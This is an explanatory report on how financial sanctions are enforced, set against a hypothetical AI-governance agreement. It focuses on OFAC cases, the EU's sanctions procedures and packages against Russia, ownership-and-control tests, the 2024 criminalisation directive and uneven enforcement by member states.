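# Sanctions enforcement outside the United States: the EU, Britain and China

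## What does it take to enforce a financial sanction?

A financial sanction is a legal order that restricts a target's access to money, accounts or financial services. Governments impose sanctions on states, companies and individuals, usually to pressure a foreign government, hamper terrorism or carry out a United Nations decision. The United States is the best-known user, but the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have their own sanctions laws. The EU adopts sanctions jointly, and its 27 member states enforce them. In Britain, the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) enforces them. China keeps lists of foreign firms and people, and has passed laws to counter other countries' sanctions.

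An international agreement limiting the development or use of AI would need some penalty for states or companies that broke it. Financial sanctions can penalize them across borders without force. The United States might be unwilling to impose sanctions, or might break the agreement itself, so it matters what the EU, Britain and China could do.

### One asset freeze, from listing to fine

The most common financial sanction is the asset freeze, which bans dealing with a listed party's funds or making funds available to it. A small American case illustrates most of the stages of enforcing one. In 2018 the United States froze the assets of the Russian oligarch Oleg Deripaska. Gracetown, a New York property manager, kept processing payments for a company that Deripaska ultimately owned. In December 2025 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury body that administers American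 sanctions, imposed a $7.1 million penalty on Gracetown (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

A freeze begins with designation, which means putting a named person, company or body on a sanctions list. This is an administrative decision and needs no conviction. Under Britain's Libya sanctions, for example, ministers need only reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in activities such as serious human rights abuses, according to the UK Government's *Starter guide to UK sanctions*. Publishing each new name immediately gives the target less time to move its money, according to OFSI's *Financial sanctions guidance for Insolvency Practitioners*.

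Private firms then do most of the work. Banks compare their customers and payments with the list, which gives aliases, birth dates and passport details, or they pay a screening company to do it. A list cannot name every company behind which a target might stand, so each system also has an ownership and control test, the rule that decides when an unlisted company falls under the freeze because a listed party owns or controls it. The American rule covers any entity in which listed parties together hold 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. The British test also takes in a company whose transactions a listed person directs. Either way the bank has to find out who stands behind its customer, which is much harder than matching names. (Gracetown had no such excuse. Mondaq's *OFAC assesses $7m civil monetary penalty against property management company* notes that OFAC had reminded the firm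 of its obligations when it listed Deripaska.)

Anyone who holds a listed party's assets must block access to them immediately, though the listed party still owns them. The freeze covers houses, vehicles and antiques as well as bank balances. For shares, OFSI's *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs* rule out any dealing that would change their amount, location or ownership. OFAC (2025) imposed a penalty of $4,677,552 on a person who mortgaged, renovated and sold a listed individual's house.

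The holder must also report the assets to the authority, which otherwise knows little about what it has frozen. Gracetown failed to report for more than 45 months.

Some dealings remain lawful because the regulations contain exceptions that apply automatically, for example for emergencies or humanitarian work. Anything else requires a licence, which is written permission from the authority. A licence may let a listed person pay for basic necessities, or it may affect a whole business. In December 2025, OFAC allowed companies to negotiate until 17 January 2026 over the sale of the international arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

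To detect breaches, authorities depend heavily on confessions, informers and reports from banks. The US Treasury offers awards to whistleblowers whose information leads to penalties above $1 million. In Britain an investigation can end in prosecution, a civil fine, a warning letter or a published decision that names the offender. OFAC can impose civil fines under strict liability, so it need not prove that the offender knew about the breach. The penalty in the Gracetown case was more than 200 times the $31,250 total of the 24 payments involved, and it came over five years after the last payment.

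A freeze can end with removal from the list, and a target with no prospect of removal has little reason to change. The U.S. Treasury's *Iran's Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* says that sanctions aim to change behaviour and that their power comes partly from the willingness to remove names.

### Where a state can stop a payment

Freezing money is fairly simple within one country, because the bank that holds it is subject to the government that wants it frozen. International payments are harder to control. They run through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments for them in the correspondent's own currency. They also go through clearing, in which payments between banks are matched and settled, usually in the currency's home country.

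Consider a purchase described by OFAC (2026). In November 2023 Adani Enterprises, a large Indian company, paid a Dubai trader $5,672,024 for a shipload of propane. The papers gave Oman as the origin, but the gas was Iranian. A dollar payment of this kind usually travels as follows:

1. Adani tells its bank, in India or the Emirates, to pay the trader, and the bank debits Adani's account.
2. That bank keeps its dollars in an account at a correspondent bank in the United States. It sends the correspondent an instruction, normally over SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries messages between banks.
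3. The correspondent debits the account and passes the sum through an American clearing system to a second US bank, the correspondent of the trader's bank in Dubai.
4. The second correspondent credits the Dubai bank, and the Dubai bank credits the trader.

The dollar payment moves between two accounts in the United States, even though neither the buyer nor the seller is American and the gas never comes near the country.

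A government can order a payment stopped at any step within its jurisdiction. India or the Emirates could stop the payment at the first step, and the Emirates could stop it at the last. The EU can order SWIFT to disconnect a bank, which makes the second step much harder without blocking the money itself. The United States can tell its banks to refuse or freeze the payment at the third step. Banks also stop payments on their own initiative. In February 2024 the trader's bank refused one of Adani's payments, citing "internal policy", and the trader asked Adani to use an account at another Dubai bank. The trader was also asked whether the gas came from Iran. It responded with shipping papers that appear to have been false, and the money went through.

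American banks processed 32 such payments, worth $192,104,044, and OFAC acted only afterwards. It argued that Adani, a foreign company, had caused American banks to break US sanctions on Iran. The maximum fine was twice the value of the payments, and Adani settled in May 2026 for $275 million. The company had screened its sellers and ships against the American list and found no match. OFAC faulted it for ignoring suspiciously low prices, warnings from third parties, and ships that hid or faked their positions.

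The violations do not include three more Iranian cargoes, for which payment either never went through or was made entirely in dirhams, the Emirati currency. The dirham payments did not go through an American bank, so OFAC could not charge Adani with causing one to violate sanctions.

### One's own banks and other people's

The orders described so far bind people with some link to the issuing state. British sanctions, for example, apply to anyone in the UK and to British nationals and companies anywhere. Secondary sanctions instead threaten foreigners with penalties for dealing with a target, even where the dealing has no link to the sanctioning state. Kenyon writes in *Secondary Sanctions* that the United States cannot tell a foreign bank what to do at home in its home currency, but it can forbid Americans to deal with that bank. The foreign bank then has to choose between the target's business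 and its own access to dollars.

Few banks would find it hard to choose between Russian business and business in dollars. In December 2023 an American executive order threatened to sanction foreign banks that supported Russia's military industry, and banks in Turkey, China, the Emirates and Central Asia began to delay or refuse Russian payments, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions*. Wally Adeyemo, a senior US Treasury official, explained in the Kyiv Independent's *US Treasury says threat to sanction 3rd country banks has impacted Russian* that large banks' Russian business is tiny compared with their business in dollars.

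The threat of a penalty can work before the penalty takes legal effect. On 28 August 2026 (Willkie, *FinCEN and OFAC target Banque Misr UAE for its continued support*, 2026), the US Treasury proposed to bar the Emirati operations of the Egyptian bank Banque Misr from correspondent accounts in the United States. The Treasury estimated that the bank had handled about $1.8 billion for 103 companies with possible links to Iran's covert banking networks. The rule would also require American banks to take reasonable steps against payments from Banque Misr UAE that reached them through a third bank. It is formally a measure against money laundering, but like a financial sanction it threatens a bank with losing access to American banks. Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) points out that many banks that faced such proposals in the past closed before the rule was final.

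Secondary sanctions are less effective against a bank that has little dollar business to lose, or one too important to punish. After China's larger banks stopped taking yuan payments from Russian firms in April 2024, Russian businesses turned to smaller Chinese banks and trade began to recover, according to GIS's *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*. Washington can legally sanction the big Chinese banks too, but it has hesitated because many American companies would then be unable to pay their Chinese suppliers, a problem described in the Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia*.

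OFAC is nonetheless the standard against which other enforcers are measured. This single agency, "small but powerful" in the words of Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), drafts the rules, grants the licences and imposes the fines, and it polices a currency used worldwide. In 2025 it announced 14 penalties and settlements. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* puts their total at more than $265 million, against about $49 million in 2024, though a single case accounted for about 81 percent of the 2025 figure. Foreign banks pay as well. A French bank agreed in 2018 to pay about $54 million over dealings with Cuba, Iran and Sudan, even though it had come forward voluntarily, according to Willkie's *French bank settles sanctions charges* (2018). Fines on this scale give foreign banks a reason to turn away doubtful customers before OFAC asks, and the possible loss of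 dollar accounts is a stronger reason.

### Why a large financial centre is not enough

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard explanation of this power, which starts from the shape of economic networks. A new bank gains most by joining the system that other banks already use, so connections concentrate in a few hubs, and a bank loses by leaving a hub unless everyone else leaves too. SWIFT grew this way, from about 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions by 2016. Its founders wanted cheaper, safer messages and were not thinking about coercion.

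A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards can observe everyone, and the second the chokepoint effect. *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (Shalal, 2026) reports a recent example of watching, a US Treasury analysis that identified nearly $15 billion in suspected Iranian covert banking between January 2025 and August 2026. The proposal against Banque Misr UAE is an attempt to shut a bank out.

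Farrell and Newman argue that to collect information through a hub or cut others off from it, a state needs domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies, as well as the right location. They test this by comparing finance with the internet, two networks in which the United States is central. In finance, the United States and its allies have the institutions to do both. On the internet, the United States can collect information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be excluded, so it could not cut them off. Farrell and Newman add that states sharing control of hubs have to agree before they can use them, a condition that matters a good deal for Europe.

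Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, accepts much of this but doubts how much such coercion achieves. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) argues that control of a hub makes coercion easier and reduces the need for allies, so states will try it more often. But the target will not necessarily give in. American financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had won no concessions when Drezner wrote, although secondary sanctions had worked against America's own allies in Europe. The $15 billion supports both views, since it shows how much the United States can see and how much money Iran could apparently still move after years of sanctions.

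Drezner's objection seems right. It distinguishes a state's ability to make banks obey its order and do real harm to the target from its ability to get the target to do what it wants. Enforcement capacity concerns the first, and a state can have plenty of it and still fail at the second. Drezner also cites a point by Michael Mastanduno that is relevant to capacity: the opportunity to exploit a network and the willingness to do so often do not go together. The large Chinese banks are an example.

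Farrell and Newman's two conditions therefore need some unpacking before they can serve to compare the EU, Britain and China. "Domestic institutions" covers both the law on paper and the people who apply it, and these can differ widely in strength. Willingness has to come in separately. That gives four tests:

- Legal power: whether the state can bind its own banks, reach companies that listed parties own or control, punish breaches and, if it chooses, penalise foreigners.
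- Staff and information: whether it has enough investigators, and enough reports from banks, to discover breaches and prove them. Private firms do the screening and freezing, and Gjesvik (2023), in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, argues that states' hold over the companies that run such networks is more contested than the theory assumes.
- Financial reach: whether foreigners need its currency, banks or payment systems badly enough that losing them would hurt.
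- Ability to decide and hold to a decision: whether it can agree on a target, act before the money moves, and keep the measure in place when its own companies start to lose business or the target hits back.

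## How does the EU adopt sanctions, and whom do they bind?

The EU's 27 member governments adopt sanctions together in the Council of the EU, where their ministers meet. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they have mostly acted through "packages", which combine new listings, trade bans and changes to earlier rules. The European Court of Auditors, in *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026), counts 21 packages up to August 2026 and calls them the most comprehensive sanctions the EU has ever adopted. Most of the evidence on how the EU uses sanctions therefore comes from the Russian case.

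### From proposal to law

The Council of the EU's *How the EU adopts and reviews sanctions* sets out the procedure:

1. The High Representative, who is the EU's foreign policy chief (currently Kaja Kallas), proposes the measures.
2. Diplomats from the member states examine the proposal in working groups. It then goes to Coreper II, the committee of the states' ambassadors to the EU.
3. The Council adopts a decision, which requires unanimity.
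4. An asset freeze or other economic measure also needs a regulation, which spells out exactly what people must and must not do. The High Representative and the European Commission, the EU's executive, propose it jointly, and the Council adopts it.
5. The EU publishes both texts in its Official Journal. They usually take effect on the same day.

The regulation applies directly in every member state, so banks must freeze accounts without waiting for a national law. A listed person is notified by letter or published notice, and can ask the Council to reconsider the listing or can sue in the EU's General Court.

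Much of the bargaining happens before the formal steps begin. The Commission became the main drafter in 2022, according to Johannes Schäffer's *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). It first meets ambassadors individually or in small groups, in sessions known as "confessionals", to learn what each government will not accept, then circulates a full draft.

Schäffer also points out that the treaties require less unanimity than the Council practises. The decision in step 3 needs every government's agreement, but under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the regulation in step 4 needs only a qualified majority, normally 55 percent of the member states with 65 percent of the population. The Council has made this rule irrelevant in practice by writing almost every detail, including the names, into the unanimous decision, which the regulation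 then largely copies.

Schäffer would return to short decisions that set the aims and the criteria for listing, and leave the rest to a majority vote. The EU did something similar in its 1998 sanctions on Yugoslavia. But a short decision still needs unanimity, so a government that values its veto can refuse to sign any decision that lets a majority choose whom to list. The EU's top court has also held that detailed decisions are generally lawful. Schäffer's proposal would help much more with a government that is reluctant but embarrassed to block everything than with one that is willing to do so.

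EU sanctions decisions expire unless they are renewed. Most last 12 months, but the economic sanctions on Russia were renewed for only six months at a time until June 2026, when EU leaders agreed to the first 12-month extension, according to dpa's *EU extends Russia sanctions for the first time by twelve months* (2026). They now run until 31 July 2027, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Any member government can end sanctions by vetoing their extension. None has yet gone through with this against Russia, and Schäffer, who dislikes expiry dates, concedes that the sanctions have lasted more than a decade in spite of them.

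### What one veto can do

The Council meant to adopt its 20th package of sanctions on Russia by the fourth anniversary of the invasion of Ukraine, but Hungary and Slovakia blocked it the day before, on 23 February 2026. RFE/RL's *Hungary, Slovakia Block New EU Sanctions On Russia* (2026) reports that both wanted Russian oil to flow again through the Druzhba pipeline, and that neither objected to anything in the package. The pipeline crosses Ukraine and had been shut since 27 January. Ukraine said a Russian drone had damaged it, while the two governments accused Ukraine of not wanting to repair it. Hungary was also holding up a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine, to which it did not have to contribute. Several ministers suspected that the dispute was really about Hungary's election in April.

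Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister, lost that election on 12 April. The oil flowed again on 23 April, and the Council adopted the package the same day.

The package was late and weaker than the February proposal, which would have banned Europeans from providing any maritime services for Russian crude oil shipments. S&P Global's *EU to revisit blocked Russia sanctions, prepare 21st package* (2026) notes that the final text contained only a legal basis for imposing such a ban later. Orbán had pushed to weaken measures on Russian energy, but Hungary's opposition probably does not fully explain the change. The EU also wants to coordinate the ban with the G7, and its shipping states Greece, Malta and Cyprus raised concerns about their fleets during the earlier argument over an oil embargo.

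Even a short delay can weaken a financial sanction. If the EU takes two months to adopt one, a bank that hears in February that it may be cut off has until April to move its euros and find another route for its customers' payments.

Orbán's defeat removed the most persistent blocker, but the 21st package was also delayed. On 22 July 2026 the Greek news site Enikos, in *ΕΕ* (2026), reported that Greece, Austria and others were holding it up for reasons of national interest, now that they could no longer hide behind Hungary. The delay was brief this time, and the ambassadors reached agreement the next day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Ambassadors Agree 21st Sanctions Package against Russia* (2026).

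In *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Matthias Goldmann and Alberto Alemanno argue that the EU's treaties, which let a single member state veto sanctions, have been a bigger problem than Hungary. Even Germany has blocked sanctions on Israeli politicians, and Cyprus held up sanctions on Belarus in 2020 because it wanted tougher measures against Turkey. The state with the closest ties to a target has the strongest reason to use its veto, so a foreign power needs to win over only one government to stop the other 26 from acting.

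Goldmann and Alemanno would avoid the need for unanimity by basing more measures on treaty provisions that allow majority votes. The EU used its trade powers to phase out Russian fossil fuels, and in December 2025 it used an economic emergency clause, Article 122, to keep Russia's central bank reserves frozen without renewals. These are precedents for banning trade and freezing large state assets, but they offer less support for the most common financial sanction, freezing the assets of a named person or company. Goldmann and Alemanno say only that such measures "might plausibly" count as trade policy, and a listed company would surely test that in court.

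### Who has to obey

EU sanctions bind EU nationals wherever they are, companies incorporated in a member state, everyone within the EU, and everyone aboard a ship or aircraft under a member state's jurisdiction. They also bind foreign companies for any business they do wholly or partly in the EU. A French banker working in Dubai therefore has to comply, and so does a Chinese bank for its business in Frankfurt. A Dubai trader doesn't have to comply when selling to Russia from Dubai if no European staff, money or goods are involved.

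The EU invites candidate countries, members of the European Economic Area and several eastern neighbours to adopt matching sanctions, which somewhat extends the area its sanctions cover.

The EU has argued for decades that a state may regulate its own territory and its own nationals, but that punishing foreigners for lawful business elsewhere infringes the rights of the states where they live. It took this position largely because American sanctions threatened European companies. In 1996 the United States threatened to penalise foreign companies for certain business in Cuba, Iran and Libya, and the EU responded with a blocking rule, a law that forbids people to comply with another state's sanctions. The EU extended the rule in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its secondary sanctions. Most large European companies abandoned Iran anyway, because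 they needed the American market more than the Iranian one. Besides its legal argument, the EU has a selfish reason for restraint, because each foreigner it penalises makes its complaints about the United States less convincing.

### When an unlisted company falls under the freeze

The EU's ownership and control test entered the main asset-freeze law on Russia with the 19th package, through the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2037* (2025) of 23 October 2025. "Owning" a company means holding 50 percent or more of the proprietary rights in it, or having a majority interest. "Controlling" has no closed definition, but the regulation gives eight examples:

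- having the right or power to appoint or remove most of the board;
- having appointed most of the board, for this financial year and the last, solely through one's own votes;
- controlling most of the votes alone, under an agreement with other shareholders;
- having the right to exercise a dominant influence, under a contract with the company or its articles;
- having the power to exercise that influence in practice, without holding the right;
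- having the right to use all or part of the company's assets;
- managing the business on a unified basis and publishing consolidated accounts;
- sharing the company's financial liabilities jointly and severally, or guaranteeing them.

Suppose a listed oligarch cuts a stake in a company to 40 percent but keeps the right to choose most of its directors. The American 50 percent rule would no longer cover the company, unless other listed parties held another 10 percent. Under the EU's rule, the company's funds would stay frozen because the oligarch still controls it.

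This breadth makes the test harder to evade but harder to apply. A bank can often find shareholdings in a register, but no register shows who has a dominant influence "in practice". The last example also seems very wide, because read literally it means that a listed Russian bank controls any customer whose debts it guarantees.

The same regulation dropped a reference to people and bodies "associated" with a listed party, as Pérez-Llorca's *19th EU restrictive measures package against Russia and Belarus* (2025) explains. Companies therefore no longer have to work out how far association extends. The definitions follow a 2001 counter-terrorism regulation and, according to a briefing on Mondaq, match guidance the Council had already issued. In 2025 they became binding law for the Russia freezes.

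### Reaching foreigners through European companies

The EU has found ways to hurt foreigners without claiming authority over them, all of which work by restricting whom Europeans may deal with.

Transaction bans, the most important of these for finance, forbid people under EU jurisdiction from doing business with a named bank or firm but do not freeze its assets. The 19th package imposed such bans on banks and oil traders in Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. The 20th added four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). The EU accused these banks of significantly frustrating its sanctions or of connecting to the System for Transfer of Financial Messages, Russia's substitute for SWIFT. A banned bank loses its correspondent accounts in the EU, and with them its ordinary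 access to euro payments, so the harm depends on how much euro business it did.

Some foreign institutions evidently cared about being listed by the EU. When the EU adopted the 20th package, it also removed five foreign financial firms from its lists because they had promised to stop the activities for which it had listed them. It has also listed and later delisted two Chinese banks. The five firms' promises don't prove that they changed their behaviour, but they suggest that the firms had something to lose in Europe.

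The EU also freezes the assets of foreign suppliers. According to the EEAS press release, the 20th package did this to 16 entities in China, the Emirates, Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and Belarus that had supplied Russia's arms industry with weapons systems or with goods that have both civilian and military uses. The package put 60 more companies under a milder measure, which restricts what Europeans may sell them. Of these, 28 are outside Russia, in places such as China, Turkey and Thailand. The package also banned transactions with an oil terminal in Indonesia.

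The third method targets a whole country. In June 2023 the EU adopted an "anti-circumvention tool", which lets it ban exports of particular goods to a country that lets them through to Russia. Ropes & Gray's *The EU's 20th sanctions package against Russia* dates the tool's first use, against Kyrgyzstan, to April 2026. EU officials had found from trade data that Kyrgyzstan was receiving a surge of European goods that Russia needed for drones and missiles, and that these goods were going on to Russia. The Commission blamed a "systematic and persistent failure" by the Kyrgyz authorities to stop this.

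The ban covers two product groups, which EU statements call computer-controlled machine tools and radios. The customs codes in Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026) show that "radios" also includes the switches and routers that run computer networks. The ban cuts off honest Kyrgyz phone companies and workshops from their European suppliers along with the smugglers, which may be one reason the EU waited so long. Kyrgyzstan is a small market, and the EU has not used the tool against China, Turkey or the Emirates, where it has only listed individual firms.

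### Are these secondary sanctions?

EU officials have a respectable case for saying no. These orders bind only people under EU jurisdiction. A Laotian bank that joins the Russian messaging network breaks no European law, and the EU does not fine it. Any state may decide whom its own companies trade with. The stated purpose of the orders is also to stop others from undermining existing EU sanctions, and the Kyrgyz ban concerns goods that originally came from Europe.

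But the United States could say nearly all of this about its own secondary sanctions. The EU's ban on the Laotian bank works the same way, with euros in place of dollars. Connecting to a Russian messaging network need not involve any European money, goods or people. The EU is also willing to delist firms that promise to change, which suggests that it wants to alter what foreigners do abroad as well as keep Europeans out of it.

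A ban imposed for joining the Russian network is therefore a secondary sanction, whatever the EU calls it, and so is a freeze on a Chinese supplier whose goods never passed through Europe. The export ban on Kyrgyzstan is not a secondary sanction, because it controls European goods and doesn't penalise anyone for other dealings with Russia.

The EU's threat to foreign banks is still a good deal weaker than the American one. The US order of December 2023, which made banks in several countries pull back from Russia, let officials in Washington choose the targets. The EU can also warn banks by publishing its grounds for listing, but all 27 member governments must agree on each name. A big bank in a country with allies in the Council is therefore much less likely to be listed than a small one in Laos.

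### The latest packages

After the 21st package in July 2026, the EU moved towards "rolling" listings, adding names as cases are ready instead of saving them for the next package. The first large result came on 12 October, when foreign ministers in Luxembourg approved the biggest single addition to the Russia list since the full-scale invasion. h.ua's *Рада ЄС схвалила найбільше з початку війни розширення санкцій проти Росії* (2026) reports that this added 743 people and 826 organisations, taking the list from about 3,000 entries to about 4,600. The 20th package, which had been the largest in two years, contained 120 listings. The Council separately listed 77 people over Russian elections in occupied parts of Ukraine.

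Kallas said that more than half of the October names have ties to ballistic missile production, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026). The round shows that 27 governments can agree on many names at once when the targets are Russian arms makers, whom no member state has much reason to protect. It is weaker evidence of financial pressure, because some of these organisations were already under EU sanctions and an engineer at a Russian missile plant is unlikely to keep savings in Europe.

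Meduza and h.ua both call the October round the 22nd package, but the EU has given that number to a later proposal. On 23 November 2026 the Commission proposed to cut 60 more banks off from SWIFT, act against crypto platforms and list 70 more ships, according to ABC News' *EU proposes sweeping new Russia sanctions targeting banks, crypto and sports events* (2026). The Commission also wants to refuse visas to Russians who have fought in Ukraine. The financial targets include the crypto exchange KuCoin and 16 other banks, payment firms and crypto companies in Serbia, Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Canada and Central Asia, according to Mamrov's *Послы ЕС пока не могут согласовать новый пакет антироссийских санкций* (2026), a Russian state media summary of a Reuters story. Canada is a G7 member, so the EU is no longer limiting such proposals to small states with little influence in Europe.

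The package was not yet law on 8 December 2026 because the ambassadors were still arguing over the final text. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026), also citing Reuters, reported that the Commission hoped the package would be adopted by the end of the month and that the visa ban was the most disputed part.

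## How evenly do member states enforce EU sanctions?

Member states must enforce the sanctions the Council adopts. Each government names one or more national competent authorities to apply sanctions, grant licences or handle breaches. The Commission advises these authorities and can take a government to court for neglecting its duties, but it cannot fine a bank for paying a sanctioned oligarch.

People complained about uneven enforcement well before 2022. While Britain was still in the EU, the British defence think tank RUSI wrote in *A New Direction for EU Sanctions* that some member states lacked the resources or political will to enforce sanctions strictly, and that this could create opportunities for evasion.

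### Who does the work in Germany, the Netherlands and Italy

In Germany, the central bank (the Bundesbank) licenses payments that involve frozen money, and an export control agency called BAFA licenses goods. In 2023 Germany added a Central Office for Sanctions Enforcement, within the customs administration, to trace listed people's property. Customs officers investigate suspected crimes, and ordinary public prosecutors prosecute the cases.

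In the Netherlands the finance ministry licenses payments from frozen accounts. The central bank and the financial markets regulator check that banks and other financial firms screen their customers properly. Customs and a fiscal police service, the FIOD, investigate suspected crimes for the public prosecutors.

Italy relies more on a single body, the Financial Security Committee, which is based in the finance ministry and brings together other ministries, the central bank and the police. The committee licenses the use of frozen funds. The Guardia di Finanza, a police force that specialises in financial crime, finds the assets and investigates breaches, and the state property agency looks after frozen villas and yachts. Until the end of 2025, Italy treated a breach of an asset freeze mainly as an administrative offence, punishable by a fine without a criminal trial.

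A bank with branches in all three countries therefore deals with three sets of officials over the same EU regulation. The arrangements also keep changing. Latvia recently gave the role of competent authority for sanctions to its financial intelligence unit, the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

### What the courts have punished

Some states impose heavy sentences. In July 2026 a Finnish court sentenced the businessman Risto Riihimäki to three years and eight months in prison for exporting trucks and trailers to Russia, according to the Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews (2026). Global Sanctions, a website where lawyers track enforcement, lists an 11-year sentence in Latvia for an Azerbaijani who exported equipment to the Russian military. In two much smaller cases on the site, a Latvian company paid €39,000 for importing 50 packages of Russian timber, and an Estonian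 court gave a nine-month suspended sentence to a man who had written over 100 articles for Russian media.

It is hard to tell from these sentences which country is strictest, because the crimes were so different. But European authorities do tend to pursue trade in goods. Most of the recent cases that Global Sanctions lists for Germany, Finland, Estonia and Latvia involve goods, such as the 111 luxury cars that two Germans sent to Russia, and none is a large fine on a bank like those OFAC imposes. European banks may rarely break sanctions, or the authorities may rarely investigate them or may settle such cases without publicity.

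### A minimum standard for criminal law

In 2024 the EU adopted Directive 2024/1226, which requires member states to make serious breaches of sanctions a crime. Unlike a regulation, a directive does not apply directly to banks and companies. It obliges governments to change their own laws, a step known as transposition. According to Global Sanctions, states must criminalise the following when someone does it intentionally and in breach of EU sanctions:

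- making funds or other resources available to a listed party;
- failing to freeze a listed party's funds;
- letting a listed person into the country;
- doing banned business with a foreign state or bodies that it controls;
- trading in banned goods;
- providing banned financial or other services;
- evading sanctions, for example by moving funds to a third party, giving false information or failing to report a listed party's funds.

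A member state may exempt most of this conduct when it involves less than €10,000, but it must add up repeated offences of the same kind by the same offender, so someone who makes four payments of €4,000 to a listed oligarch crosses the threshold. Because the exemption is optional, a single payment of €9,000 can be a crime in one member state and not in another.

The requirement of intent matters more for finance, because the Directive requires states to punish serious negligence only in trade in military goods and in "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. States therefore need not make it a crime for a bank to carelessly leave a listed person's account open. OFAC could fine the same bank under strict liability, and an EU state may choose to adopt a similar rule.

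The Directive also sets a minimum for the maximum penalties in national law, so judges can still impose much less. For individuals, the maximum prison term must be at least one, three or five years, depending on the offence. For companies, the maximum fine must be at least 1 percent of turnover or €8 million for some offences, and at least 5 percent or €40 million for others.

Because member states can base maximum fines on either a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, the maximum for a large firm can vary widely between them. If a bank with a turnover of €10 billion commits one of the more serious offences, a state that uses the percentage must set the maximum fine at €500 million or more. A state that uses the fixed sum can set it at €40 million, about a seventh of what Adani agreed to pay OFAC.

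Some of the Directive's less prominent duties may do as much for consistency as its penalties. Each state must name a body to coordinate its police and prosecutors with the authorities that apply sanctions. It must also give investigators effective tools, protect people who report breaches, and collect annual statistics on investigations and prosecutions. Comparable statistics would make it much easier to see which states enforce sanctions and which only have laws against breaking them. Each government still decides how many investigators to hire and which cases to bring.

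### Who has complied

Member states had until 20 May 2025 to transpose the Directive. In July 2025 the Commission opened infringement procedures against 18 of them for failing to do so. The procedure starts with a letter of formal notice and can proceed to a reasoned opinion, the last warning before the Commission can take the state to the EU's Court of Justice.

By autumn 2026 the Commission had closed six of the 18 cases. Twelve were still open, and five of those, against Austria, France, Ireland, Poland and Spain, had reached the reasoned opinion. The number of closed cases had not changed since June, when O'Kane (2026), in *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive*, also gave it as six. The details in Global Sanctions allow a finer division:

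| Position in autumn 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| The Commission never opened a case | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden |
| Case closed | Croatia, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Romania |
| Case open, although the state has passed a law | Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Hungary, Italy, Malta |
| Case open, no new law yet | Bulgaria, France, Ireland, Poland, Slovenia, Spain |
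| Not bound by the Directive | Denmark |

Well over a year after the deadline, 14 of the 26 states bound by the Directive had no case open against them. The other 12 have made different amounts of progress. Italy amended its criminal code in December 2025, and the Commission has simply not closed the case. Austria also changed its law, but the Commission considers the changes too weak. Slovenia had taken no legislative steps. France, which has some of the EU's largest banks, had a bill waiting in a parliamentary committee.

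The table is a poor guide to enforcement, because a state can pass a good law and never use it, and states without a new law still have older penalties for breaking sanctions. The Netherlands told the Commission that its existing law was sufficient. Denmark is not bound because it has an opt-out from EU criminal law, but it strengthened its own law along similar lines.

### What the auditors found

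The best recent evidence on how evenly member states apply sanctions is the European Court of Auditors' Special Report 30/2026, published on 10 November 2026. The auditors examined how well the Commission supported and monitored member states' work on trade sanctions against Russia from February 2022 to the end of 2025. They asked whether the Commission coordinated this work effectively, whether the law was clear, whether states enforced it consistently, whether the Commission's guidance and monitoring helped, and whether trade changed.

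The auditors sent questionnaires, read internal documents, analysed trade data and interviewed officials. They visited Bulgaria, Germany, Latvia, the Netherlands and Poland, and made a fact-finding trip to Britain. Outside experts on customs and on trade with Russia checked a draft. The auditors left out energy, financial sanctions and the Council's political decisions.

The sanctions greatly reduced trade. The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026) reports that the EU's goods trade with Russia fell from €253 billion in 2021 to €58 billion in 2025. Direct exports of the goods the Russian military needs most have largely stopped, but European parts still turn up in newly made Russian missiles and drones. EU exports of certain sensitive goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Turkey have risen together with those countries' exports of the same goods to Russia and Belarus.

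Uneven enforcement is one of the reasons. The auditors describe "forum-shopping", in which a company exports its goods through a member state with less stringent controls. Customs officers in the Baltic states ask for more documents than others before they let sanctioned goods leave, while those in Italy and Bulgaria ask for fewer. Because goods move freely within the EU, a German exporter whose papers would not satisfy a Latvian officer can try the Bulgarian border instead, so the least strict state affects enforcement much more than the strictest.

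States also differ in the staff and systems their authorities have to enforce sanctions. The auditors found that some of the law's key terms were ambiguous, which makes enforcement less even. The Commission has published comprehensive guidance on the rules, but it is not legally binding, so two authorities can still apply the same rule differently. States do not make full use of the EU's systems for exchanging information either.

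The Commission monitors how sanctions affect the Russian economy and trade flows but pays less attention to what happens inside the EU, so it would struggle to measure the effect of uneven enforcement. Mihails Kozlovs, who led the audit, told The Brussels Times that the available data could not show what full and consistent enforcement would have achieved. The audit establishes that forum-shopping is a real risk but does not estimate its size.

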